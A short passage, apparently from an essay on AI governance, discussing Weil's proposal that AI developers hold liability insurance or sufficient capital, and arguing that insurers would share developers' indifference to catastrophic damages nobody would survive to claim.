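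Weil's insurance requirement, which he calls a hybrid of liability and regulation, would work similarly. A developer would need either a policy or enough capital, so insurers and investors would in effect decide whether to grant a licence. Unlike officials, they would have money at stake, but they would have no more reason than the developer to worry about damages that nobody would be alive to claim.
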